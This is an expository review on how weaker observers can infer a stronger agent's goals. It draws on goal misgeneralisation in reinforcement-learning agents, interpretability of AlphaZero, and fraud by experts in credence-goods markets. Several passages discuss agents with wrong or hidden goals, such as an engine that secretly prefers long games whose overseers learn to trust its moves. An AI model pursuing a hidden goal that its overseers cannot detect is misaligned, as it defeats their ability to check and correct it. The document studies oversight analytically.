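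Armstrong and colleagues also built an agent that looked at the new levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by comparing two pictures. After one such choice and more training, the agent collected 72% of the coins. The person chose the goal the agent should have, which is easier than inferring the goal it already has. But the result shows that an observer may need little help once someone has found the right candidates and a situation where they differ.

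Varying the training levels also helps. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin.

### When the right goal isn't on the list

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because colour influenced its choice more than shape did.

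*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests instead that some agents that seemed to care about shape had just learned to look for red light. A screen makes yellow by combining red and green light, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking for either one. An agent that looked for red would choose a red line over a yellow gem, as if it cared about shape, while one that looked for green would choose the gem, as if it cared about the colour yellow. In tests, agents' choices between a green line and a red line predicted their choices between the gem and the red line.

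Even a person who could follow every move would probably have listed "yellow things" and "lines" as the possible goals and missed the real one. A stronger agent may notice even more features of its surroundings that wouldn't occur to its observers.

An observer can sometimes detect a wrong goal with a simple count, without understanding the agent's route. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the chest-and-key game that Thorstad describes. Its test levels had at most three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake.

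Knowing how an agent was trained can also help. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target first and then on another. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. Each agent's choices were surprisingly consistent. The researchers used some of the pairs to give each object a score, and from those scores they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

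Agents trained on one target and then another often kept some of their preference for features of the first. Reversing the order of the targets could also change what an agent ended up preferring. An observer who knew only about the latest stage of training could therefore infer the wrong goal.

Brown and Young also built a simple model of how preferences change during training, which predicted the agents' choices well from their training history alone. A weaker observer could use such a model without judging the agent's moves. So far it has worked only on agents in small mazes, and Brown and Young fitted it to choices they had already recorded from similar agents.

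### Judging ability by the plan or the result

An observer who can't follow an agent's moves also has to judge how capable the agent is, to know how far to trust its judgement. In *Outcome or Strategy?*, Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2016) studied how people judge intelligence by showing them animations of a mouse searching a maze for food. Some mice searched efficiently, while others forgot where they had been or moved partly at random. Participants rated each mouse's intelligence from 1 to 5.

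In the first experiment, 12 people mostly judged the mouse by how well it searched. They rated an efficient mouse 4.7 if it found the food quickly and 4.6 if it was unlucky and had to search everywhere.

To simulate luck, the researchers gave some mice information about where the food was. People gave those mice a lower average rating of 3.9, presumably because they assumed the mice didn't have this information and were searching badly. This was the only case in the study where the agent knew more than the observers realised, and its extra knowledge made it look less intelligent.

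In the second experiment, 19 of the 30 online participants judged the mouse by its strategy. The other 11 judged it largely by the result, and rated an efficient mouse about 1.5 points higher when it was lucky. When the animation stopped before the mouse found the food, they rated good and bad choices about the same.

Later work suggests that the observer's own ability matters. Kryven, Ullman and colleagues found in *Plans or Outcomes* that people used both the plan and the result as evidence, and relied more on the result when they had less context or were less able to work out the plan. Kryven (2018) reports in *Attributed Intelligence* that people who were worse at planning were more likely to judge by the result.

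Relying on results makes sense for someone who can't evaluate the plan, but a single result may be luck. Relying on results also requires knowing the goal, as everyone in these experiments did.

### A program that learns to infer goals

Programs can learn to infer goals from experience, without being given a formula for how agents choose. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to watch agents in small grids and predict what they would do next. In one experiment, each agent preferred one of four objects. From a single trip, the network could often predict which object an agent would go for in a new grid. It predicted the same choice more confidently when the agent had gone out of its way to reach the object than when the agent had taken the nearest one.

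The researchers then trained the network on 120 more complicated agents and tested it on 120 new ones. Some of the agents couldn't see the grid, some saw only their immediate surroundings, and some could also remember what they had seen. The network identified each agent's kind. It also separated one kind into agents that followed walls on the left and agents that followed walls on the right, a difference the researchers hadn't known about.

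People also adjust to individual agents. In *Beyond rationality*, Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger found that people quickly learn someone's habitual movements and ignore them when inferring that person's goal.

The network saw the whole grid, while many of the agents saw only a small part of it or nothing, so it was not a weaker observer. The method might still work on stronger agents, since the network learns what different agents tend to do and doesn't have to judge whether their moves are good. But it needs many similar agents to learn from, and in a simpler experiment with agents that moved at random, its predictions were worse for kinds of agent it hadn't trained on. For the first agent of a new and more capable kind, the network would have no similar agents to learn from.

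## Concepts extracted from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

An observer who can't understand an agent's moves may learn more by looking inside it. Stockfish's code is public, so anyone can read in it that the engine is trying to win. AlphaZero, a chess program from the AI company DeepMind, is much harder to read. It learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and stores what it learned as unlabelled numbers in a neural network.

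AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search. The network takes a position, gives every move a probability and estimates the result of the game. The search uses the network to explore possible continuations and choose a move. During training, the network learned to predict the search's choices and the results of AlphaZero's games. AlphaZero's developers knew its final goal, because they had trained it to get the best result it could, but they didn't know which features of a position it had learned to look for.

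### Human concepts in the network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for ideas that a chess player would recognise. They took positions from human games and calculated the value of many familiar concepts in each one, such as how safe the king is or whether a player still has both bishops. They trained a linear probe for each concept and each layer of the network. The probe multiplies each neuron's activation (the number it produces for a given position) by a weight and adds up the results. If the total matches the concept's value in positions the probe hasn't seen, that layer contains the information in an easily readable form.

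The probes could read many of the concepts with high but not perfect accuracy. Most became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Accuracy usually rose through the first 10 of the network's 20 main layers and then levelled off. Probes on an untrained network did badly, so the high accuracy depended on the network's training.

A network can contain a concept without using it to judge positions. McGrath and colleagues tested which concepts mattered by trying to reproduce AlphaZero's estimate of the result from human concepts alone. Using only the number of pieces on each side, they found that AlphaZero had learned to value the pieces much as chess books do. Material affected its estimates early in training, and piece mobility and king safety became important later. Probes could also detect Stockfish's score for each side's combination of pieces in early layers, but this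 score had almost no effect on the estimate. An observer who relied on probes alone might have thought that AlphaZero relied on it to judge positions.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, compared games played by AlphaZero at different points in training before he had seen the other results. He thought the program had first learned what the pieces were worth and then improved mainly in its understanding of king safety. The network analysis found roughly the same order, so a very strong player could work out some of what AlphaZero had learned just by studying its games.

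Probes can find only concepts that people have already thought of. McGrath and colleagues also searched the network for recurring patterns without deciding in advance what to look for, but they couldn't explain most of the patterns they found in its later layers. A stronger agent's most useful ideas may be among the patterns that people can't explain.

### Finding concepts without names

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find such ideas and teach them to people. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone else can learn and use to solve a task. Like McGrath and colleagues, they represent a concept as a list of weights on the network's neurons. They had no human labels to train the weights on, so they used AlphaZero's preferences between possible continuations.

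They start with the line of play that AlphaZero's search likes best in some position, and a line that it considers clearly worse. The network produces one set of activations, z⁺, for each position in the preferred line and another, z⁻, for each position in the rejected one. Schut and colleagues then look for the smallest vector v that scores the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one at every depth t:

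minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Making it small leaves most weights at zero, so the vector depends on only a few neurons. As written, the formula allows a useless solution where every weight is zero and both lines always get the same score. A working version needs an extra requirement, such as a minimum gap between the scores.

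Suppose a network has three neurons and the gap must be at least 1:

| Position | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move of the preferred line | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After one move of the rejected line | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After two moves of the preferred line | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| After two moves of the rejected line | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Neuron 1 is higher by 2 in the preferred line after one move and again after two, while each of the other neurons is higher in one comparison and lower in the other. The smallest vector that works gives neuron 1 a weight of 0.5 and ignores the rest. With this vector, the preferred line scores 1.5 against 0.5 after one move, and 2 against 1 after two. The idea behind the plan may therefore be whatever neuron 1 detects.

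Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality and look for a vector that scores the preferred line lower. They also add rejected lines that branch off later in the plan, so that v is less likely to capture an accidental difference. They exclude pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, since the choice between the two may have been arbitrary.

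To improve their chances of finding new ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They also chose layers of the network where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In one such layer, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games.

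Further tests are needed to show that a vector found this way represents a real concept. That layer has 16,384 neurons, and the lines from one position supply far fewer conditions than that, so some vector will almost always fit them, even if it captures nothing of general use.

### Choosing what to teach

The main test was whether another program could learn the concept. For each vector, Schut and colleagues found more positions in which the vector scored AlphaZero's preferred line above a rejected one. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained this student to copy the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the others.

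Students who practised on examples of a concept improved much more than students who practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In 50 passes through a small set of examples, they learned as much about the concept as AlphaZero learned in 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. But they also improved more on random positions, so they probably learned some general chess skill too.

This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to how they chose the student, which had to be bad at the concept at the start. Many of the rejected vectors may therefore represent ideas that even weak versions of AlphaZero had already learned, so the figure doesn't show that 97.6% of AlphaZero's ideas are impossible to teach.

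Schut and colleagues then tested each remaining vector for novelty. They tried to rebuild it from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This test removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first. Out of every 1,000 original vectors, about 24 would pass the first test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

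This measure of novelty is narrow. It compares games as AlphaZero's network represents them, and it can't show that no person has had the idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage. The new part may be the kind of position in which AlphaZero applies the idea.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles and gave them to four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held a world championship title. The study had three phases:

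1. The players tried to find the best continuation in a set of puzzles, four for each concept.
2. They saw the same puzzles again, this time with the continuations that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. They tried to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Each player studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting repeats. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, and never told the players which puzzles belonged together or what a concept was supposed to be. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

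| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. The starting score shows how unusual the puzzles were, since even the amateurs on Lichess agreed with Stockfish more than 25% of the time in positions from their own games.

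The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. They solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept, which Schut and colleagues call statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. By the usual calculation, eight rises, three ties and two falls with this average would give at least 0.3. The improvement is probably real, but less certain than the published figure suggests.

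It is also unclear why the grandmasters improved. Schut and colleagues report no control group, such as players who practised on the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, or who studied lines from unrelated positions. The grandmasters might simply have got used to the puzzles, or realised that the obvious move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility but think it less likely with players of this standard, who look for surprising moves all the time. The student programs did have a comparison group, so the evidence that the concepts can be taught is stronger for programs than for people.

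### Qc1 instead of Rxh5

In one example position, Black's king is exposed on the right-hand side of the board, and White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack it. Most players would capture on that side with a rook (Rxh5) and try to break through. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, which moves the queen away and starts shifting White's pieces to the other side of the board.

According to Schut and colleagues, the plan with Qc1 is the only one that keeps White's advantage, even though it looks wrong because it takes the pressure off the king and is slow enough to give Black time to prepare. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

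Another puzzle contains a real queen sacrifice. One of the grandmasters suggested developing a bishop to e3, which follows the usual principles. AlphaZero plays the bishop two squares further, to g5. Black attacks it with a pawn, and the bishop retreats to e3, where the grandmaster wanted to put it. The pawn move weakens the position of Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it seems to achieve nothing. A few moves later, AlphaZero can give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose.

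The bishop's detour and the sacrifice are parts of one plan, but an observer watching the moves one at a time would probably mistake the detour for indecision and the sacrifice for a blunder. AlphaZero's continuation shows what the detour was for. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common. They compared its vector with those of familiar concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these only slightly narrow down what the concept is. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a 2025 position paper, argues that people will need new words for machine concepts that humans lack. The grandmasters made some progress without new words. Chess coaches also teach by giving students sets of similar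 puzzles, and a player can learn to recognise a type of position before being able to describe it.

### What the players learned about AlphaZero's aims

The study concerns AlphaZero's intermediate aims. The grandmasters already knew its final goal, so the study can't show whether looking inside an agent reveals an unknown one. Schut and colleagues say that every plan has the same terminal goal, the best possible result, as well as instrumental goals that depend on the position, such as winning a particular piece.

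The scores measure whether players found AlphaZero's moves, but the players' comments are better evidence of whether they knew what the moves were for. One player explained that a quiet queen move in another puzzle stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared a pawn advance on the other side of the board. The player called the plan behind it "not natural" because it meant opening lines near White's own king. These comments suggest that at least some players understood the purpose of the moves as well as remembering them.

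Knowing the intermediate aims can also help an observer who is unsure of the final goal. Suppose someone suspects that AlphaZero values attacking the king for its own sake. In most positions with a strong attack, an agent with that goal would play the same moves as one that only wants to win. In the Qc1 position, however, it would play Rxh5. AlphaZero's choice of Qc1 is therefore evidence that it attacks kings only when that helps it win. But the observer can conclude this only after learning that Qc1 is the better move. An observer who still thought Rxh5 was better might decide that AlphaZero wasn't trying to win, the same mistake as with the queen sacrifice earlier.

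The players learned that Qc1 was better from AlphaZero itself, which graded the puzzles and supplied the lines used for teaching. That was reasonable for a program with a known goal and an outstanding record. But if a strong engine secretly preferred long games to wins, the same method would still find vectors that distinguish its preferred lines from the others, because the inequalities record only which line the agent prefers, not why. Its students would get better at predicting its moves, and they might come to believe that those moves were the best way to win.

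AlphaZero and the grandmasters who learn from it have slightly different goals. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero plays for the best result against perfect play, while a human player also tries to exploit an opponent who is tired, short of time or weaker. A grandmaster who rejects AlphaZero's move may therefore have a good reason in a tournament.

The study also provides little evidence about observers who are much weaker than the agent. Schut and colleagues chose world-class players because they thought only people at the limits of human knowledge could learn something beyond it. They also chose which examples to show the players, after discarding nearly all the candidates. A club player shown the same continuations might not see why the final position was good for White. Schut and colleagues say that other groups may need different teaching methods.

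### Concepts that fade in later layers

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found another difficulty when they studied a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network has 270 million parameters and plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The researchers tested whether probes could detect six human concepts, including control of the centre and well-placed knights, in its 18 layers.

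In early layers, the best method detected the concepts with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy had usually fallen to between 50% and 65%. If half the positions contain the concept, guessing would be 50% accurate, so in some cases the probes did little or no better than guessing.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network becomes less human-like as it gets closer to choosing a move, but other explanations are possible. The network may have finished using a concept by then and kept only the result, or it may still represent the concept in a form that these probes can't detect. A more flexible probe did even worse, though it may have had too few examples to learn from. Whichever explanation is right, anyone trying to interpret the network will have the most trouble finding human concepts in the layers nearest the decision.

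In AlphaZero's network, McGrath and colleagues found that probe accuracy usually levelled off in later layers rather than declining, although it fell for a few concepts, such as Stockfish's measure of material. In both networks, however, familiar human concepts seem to explain the early layers better than the late ones. Schut and colleagues found their concepts in AlphaZero's late layers.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a version of chess in which the pieces start in random places on the back row. Probes trained on ordinary positions did worse. For well-placed knights, the accuracy of the best method fell from 84% to 72%. The researchers take this as a sign that the network had memorised familiar patterns instead of learning general concepts. But the network plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess, so it may have failed to detect the concepts in positions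 it plays badly. An observer can't assume that a probe that works in familiar situations will also work in new ones.

### Explanations in words

Most people would find a written explanation easier to use than a set of puzzles, but language models are bad at writing one, according to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026). Press and Golubev gave eight models positions that followed from Stockfish's best move and from a weaker one, and asked for patterns that distinguished the two groups. The models had to write each pattern as a short program so that the researchers could test it on new positions.

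Some of these new positions were near misses, in which White or Black had played Stockfish's move but lost the advantage later. Many of the models' patterns failed on these near misses. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" was true after the better move and false after the weaker one, but it was also true of the near misses, so it couldn't explain the advantage. A pattern's score was its lowest accuracy on any group of positions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1%.

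Press and Golubev then had each model collect patterns that were more common in winning positions than in losing ones. They chose from these patterns to explain particular moves. This raised Fable 5's score to 29.6%, the best of the eight but still below the average of about 35% from tossing a coin for every position. The scoring penalizes patterns that treat similar positions alike, as most sensible chess ideas do.

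Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods and preferred the new method's in about 60% of 232 choices, though the margin of error includes an even split. The figure was 75% on the questions where all the players agreed, but there were far fewer of those. Nobody tested whether the explanations helped the players to play. Press and Golubev also say their score doesn't measure whether an explanation matches the engine's own reasoning. A player could learn a correct chess principle this way and still be wrong about why Stockfish chose the move.

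*Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier system that finds the most relevant concepts in a chess engine's network and gives them to a language model, which writes a commentary. Expert players judged the results, and the paper leaves tests of whether the commentary helps beginners to future work. In Press and Golubev's comparison, the system scored 5.1% with Fable 5 as the writer. Starting from the engine's internal concepts evidently doesn't guarantee an explanation that works in new positions.

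### Learning outside the laboratory

Professional Go players have had years to learn from superhuman programs. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analysed tournament games from 1980 to 2026. For each position, it measured how much the fate of one group of stones depended on what happened elsewhere on the board. Strong programs tend to leave more of these connections unresolved than players did before 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Since then, professionals have become more like the programs in this respect.

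The timing fits the idea that people learned from the programs, but not perfectly. The rise began around 2008, when Go programs were improving but still well below professional level. It was fastest after AlphaGo's victory, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. Professionals didn't simply copy the programs' superficial habits. One group of programs tended to play further from the previous move than people do, but modern professionals play slightly closer to it than their predecessors did. Still, a historical trend has no control group, and other changes in how professionals train could have contributed.

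*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) compared chains of people in which each generation learned from the one before. Some chains were entirely human, while others included machine players in the first generation. The people in both kinds of chain started about equally good at the task. In the next generation, those who could learn from machines earned clearly more than those who had only human teachers. The chains that began with machines were still ahead in the last generation, though their estimated advantage had fallen by a little over 40%.

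People can therefore learn useful strategies from a machine and pass them on for several generations without it. But the experiment measured how much people earned, and a person can copy a profitable strategy without knowing the machine's goal.

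## Customers who cannot check an expert's work

The grandmasters could rely on AlphaZero's lines because they knew its goal and could see that it won its games. Most people who hire an expert have less evidence. If a mechanic replaces a car's cooler and the car runs again, the owner can see the result but can't tell whether a new gasket would have been enough.

In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence goods" for services like this. The seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer often can't judge it even afterwards. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast them with petrol, whose quality everyone knows, clothes, which people can inspect in the shop, and wine, which they can judge after drinking it. Medical treatment, legal advice, repairs and taxi rides in a strange city are credence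 goods.

Markets in which customers cannot check an expert's work are the best-measured human case of a weaker party judging whether a stronger one is serving its interests. A mechanic may be no cleverer than the car's owner, but has inspected the car and knows what is wrong with it. Without that information, the owner can't judge the mechanic by results either, because a mechanic who sells unnecessary coolers has the same record of working cars as an honest one. A strong chess engine with the goal of losing would be easier to detect, because it would soon have a record of defeats.

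### Three kinds of fraud

*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) uses a car's leaking cooler to explain three ways an expert can cheat. A mechanic overtreats by replacing the whole cooler when a new gasket would stop the leak, and overcharges by replacing the gasket but billing for a cooler. A mechanic undertreats by replacing only the gasket when the car needs a new cooler. Only undertreatment leaves the owner with a car that doesn't work, because the leak will probably return within days.

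Two protections matter most in this research. Verifiability means the customer can check which treatment the seller provided, so the seller has to charge for that one. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) mentions the old advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot. The part proves that the mechanic replaced something, but most owners can't tell from it whether the replacement was necessary. Liability means the seller has to provide a treatment good enough to solve the problem, which rules out undertreatment but not overtreatment or overcharging.

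The kind of fraud to expect depends on what the customer can check. Overtreatment, which means doing unnecessary work, pays only when customers can verify what they got. If a mechanic's customers never see the parts, it is cheaper to install a gasket and bill for a cooler than to install a cooler the car doesn't need.

### Reading the motive from the prices

Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed that a customer who knows nothing about repairs can sometimes work out whether a seller has a reason to cheat. Suppose a cheap repair costs the seller 2 and an expensive one costs 6. Half of all customers have a minor problem, which either repair solves, and half have a serious one, which only the expensive repair solves. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the customer, and staying at home is worth 1.6. The seller posts both prices before the diagnosis, and the customer can verify which repair they received.

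The seller's margin on each treatment is its price minus its cost. A seller who cares only about money will provide the treatment with the larger margin, whatever the customer needs.

| Prices (cheap, expensive) | Margins (cheap, expensive) | What a seller who wants only money will do | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 9 | 3 and 3 | Has no reason to lie | 3, if the seller is honest |
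| 4 and 9 | 2 and 3 | Always provides the expensive treatment | 1 |
| 5 and 8 | 3 and 2 | Always provides the cheap treatment | 0 |

At prices of 5 and 9, the seller earns 3 from either treatment and has no financial reason to lie. Cutting the cheap treatment's price to 4 rewards overtreatment, even though it looks like a better offer. Every customer then pays 9 for something worth 10 and would have done better to stay at home. If several sellers compete, customers who understand this will avoid any seller with unequal margins, and prices should fall to 3 and 7, where the seller earns 1 from either treatment.

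The customer would learn much less about the seller's motive from the treatment itself than from the margins. Suppose a car owner thinks a mechanic is equally likely to be honest or to always sell the expensive repair. An honest mechanic recommends the expensive repair half the time, so one such recommendation raises the owner's suspicion only from 50% to 67%. It would take five in a row to reach 97%, and few cars break down that often. The owner can compare the margins before handing over the car, and can judge the mechanic's choice of prices as well as the mechanic can, just as even a beginner can understand an immediate checkmate.

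If the seller is liable for solving the problem but the customer can't see which treatment was used, competition should lead to a single price for both treatments, which is 5 in this example. The seller then makes 3 on a minor problem and loses 1 on a serious one, and has nothing to gain by exaggerating. If the seller isn't liable and the customer can't see the treatment, a seller who wants only money will provide the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. Customers who expect this shouldn't pay more than 3.

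A customer has to know a seller's costs to infer the seller's motives from prices. If a discount on coolers lowers a mechanic's cost for the expensive repair from 6 to 5, prices of 5 and 9 leave margins of 3 and 4 and reward overtreatment. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Hilger in which customers can't tell which sellers have which costs, and no set of prices makes every seller honest.

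The theory also assumes that all customers have the same chance of a serious problem, and that they accept whatever treatment the seller recommends. Suppose a seller without competitors charges 6.4 for the cheap treatment and 10.4 for the expensive one. The margins are equal, and if the seller is honest, customers do as well on average as they would by staying at home. But a customer who learns that they need the expensive treatment would rather refuse it than pay 10.4 for something worth 10. If customers can refuse, the seller may have to choose unequal margins.

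The most important assumption is that sellers with nothing to gain from lying will be honest. Equal margins make cheating no more profitable than honesty, but they don't give the seller a reason to be honest. The customer has worked out what a seller who wants money would do, but has only assumed that the seller wants money and nothing that conflicts with the customer's interests.

### Test patients, taxi rides and computer repairs

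Researchers can measure fraud only if they know what the customer needs. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a patient who needed no dental treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that 50 of the dentists, or 28%, recommended treatment. Dentists did this significantly more often when the patient seemed to have low social and economic status.

Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and two colleagues sent undercover passengers on 348 taxi rides in Athens. Some passengers named their destination in Greek, as a local would. Others said in Greek that they were new to the city and asked whether the driver knew the place. A third group did the same in English. Drivers' detours were about twice as long for both groups of newcomers as for apparent locals. Overcharging, for example by inventing surcharges or manipulating the meter, rose from 6% to 22% when the passenger seemed not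 to know how Greek fares worked. Drivers apparently cheated each passenger in whichever way that passenger was least able to check.

In a later experiment in Athens, some passengers mentioned that their employer would pay for the ride. Drivers overcharged 37% of them, compared with 20% of the other passengers. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter found a similar effect in Austrian computer repair shops. The average bill was about €70, but more than 80% higher when the shop knew an insurance company would pay. Most of the difference came from unnecessary parts and charges for time nobody had worked.

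These comparisons are better evidence of motive than the overall rates of fraud. Some of the 50 dentists may have made an honest mistake or been cautious. But a technician who honestly misdiagnoses a fault has no reason to make a more expensive mistake when an insurer is paying. A shop might think that an insured customer wants a more thorough repair, which could explain some of the additional parts but not the invented hours. The researchers changed who paid and kept the job the same, so they could learn about the shops' motives without understanding every decision the technicians made, but a customer with one broken computer can't run that experiment.

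Customers may not be able to protect themselves by learning more about their problem. In a German study of computer repairs, some undercover customers suggested a diagnosis to the shop. A correct suggestion had no effect on the price, while a wrong one doubled it. Since customers who look up a fault online usually can't tell whether the diagnosis they find is correct, the researchers concluded that anyone who is unsure should not suggest one.

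### Which safeguards worked

Dulleck and colleagues compared four safeguards in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants, who played sellers and customers for 16 rounds in a market much like the one in the example above. The safeguards were liability, verifiability, reputation (customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before) and competition (customers could choose between sellers). The researchers tested all 16 combinations of present and absent safeguards.

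According to the theory, either liability or verifiability alone should have made the market fully efficient. Liability worked about as well as predicted, but verifiability had at most a minor effect. Reputation also made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it didn't protect customers from bad treatment. In markets with neither liability nor verifiability, the undertreatment rate was 53% without competition and 73% with it.

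*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) compares these results with markets of AI agents and gives a more favourable view of verifiability. It measures efficiency on a scale from 0%, where nobody trades, to 100%, where everyone trades and gets the right treatment. Among the human participants, verifiability raised efficiency from 13% to 34% in markets with competition, and from 14% to 46% in markets with both competition and reputation, still far below the 100% that the theory predicts. In markets with neither, verifiability had no significant effect on how often people traded or how well sellers treated them.

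Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck later looked for an explanation in the sellers' motives. They designed a test to distinguish sellers who cared only about their own earnings from those with other preferences, such as generosity or envy. Fewer than a quarter behaved as the standard theory assumes. When margins are equal, a generous seller treats customers well, but a seller who dislikes earning less than the customer can undertreat them at no cost. Liability works for either kind of seller because it removes the option to undertreat.

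Outside the laboratory, liability is harder to enforce. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that some diseases have no adequate treatment and that others respond to treatment partly by chance, so a patient who stays ill can't prove that the doctor did too little. A repaired car may work when the owner collects it and break down a few weeks later for an unrelated reason. A longer guarantee would cover more bad repairs, but it might also make owners careless.

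Field studies of the other safeguards have produced mixed results. In an American study by Schneider, an undercover customer told some mechanics that he was new in town and looking for a reliable garage, and told others that he was about to move away. The prospect of repeat business didn't improve the repairs, though it reduced the average diagnosis fee by about 37%. One would expect this if customers can compare fees but not repairs. German garages with more competitors nearby were less likely to cheat, but Swiss dentists recommended unnecessary treatment just as often whether they had many competitors nearby or few.

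Concern for reputation could even make an expert's work worse. A mechanic who has had to replace the engines of the last two cars may avoid replacing the next car's engine, even if it needs replacing, for fear of looking like someone who always sells new engines. Economists have modelled this possibility, but an experiment by Grosskopf and Sarin found hardly any evidence of it.

Another remedy is to have one expert diagnose and a different one treat, so that the person giving the advice doesn't profit from it. In a laboratory experiment where participants played doctors and patients, this reduced overtreatment by 26% but increased undertreatment by 19%. The overall benefit was small and not statistically significant. Changing how doctors are paid involves a similar trade-off, because payment for each service leads to overtreatment and a fixed fee for each patient leads to undertreatment.

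Second opinions reduced overtreatment in a laboratory market, but the prospect of one had no clear effect in the Swiss study. The patient told some dentists that he had put his X-ray on a website where other dentists would assess it. The dentists he told recommended treatment 27% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. A patient who does get a second opinion may also have to choose between advisers who disagree.

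### Lies and honest mistakes

A dentist who drills a healthy tooth may be greedy or may have misread the X-ray, and the patient can't tell which. The distinction matters for deciding what to do next, because better training or equipment would help with mistakes but not with greed.

Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel (2026), in *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services*, ran an experiment that contains both lies and mistakes. They recruited 220 students at a French business school, assigned half as experts and half as customers, and formed new pairs in each of 24 rounds. A third of the customers' problems were severe. A basic treatment cost the expert nothing but solved only mild problems, while a better one cost 40 points and solved both mild and severe ones. Experts who gave the basic treatment for a severe problem paid a large penalty, which acted as liability.

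The experts first saw a diagnosis, then told the customer whether the problem needed the basic or the better treatment and named a price. The customer could accept or refuse. Customers who accepted earned 100 points if the treatment worked, and they learned whether it had worked but never which treatment the expert had used. The diagnosis was always right about severe problems, but it made 0%, 5% or 20% of mild problems look severe, depending on the version of the experiment.

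Experts who saw a mild diagnosis recommended the better treatment about two-thirds of the time. Most then secretly used the basic one. About 6% of experts never lied about a mild diagnosis, while about three-quarters lied at least half the time. Experts asked for an average of 64 points when they told this lie and 43 when they admitted that a problem was mild. Customers accepted about 80% of offers, whichever treatment the expert recommended.

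The experts lied roughly equally often at every rate of diagnostic error. Vranceanu and colleagues had predicted more lying when diagnosis was less accurate. They reasoned that experts would more often provide the better treatment by mistake, so customers would be willing to pay more for it, and lying would become more profitable.

If experts have a 20% error rate, these figures imply that when they tell customers the problem is severe, roughly 40% of those statements would be true, 16% would be honest mistakes and 44% would be lies. In all three cases, the customer gets the same advice and their problem goes away.

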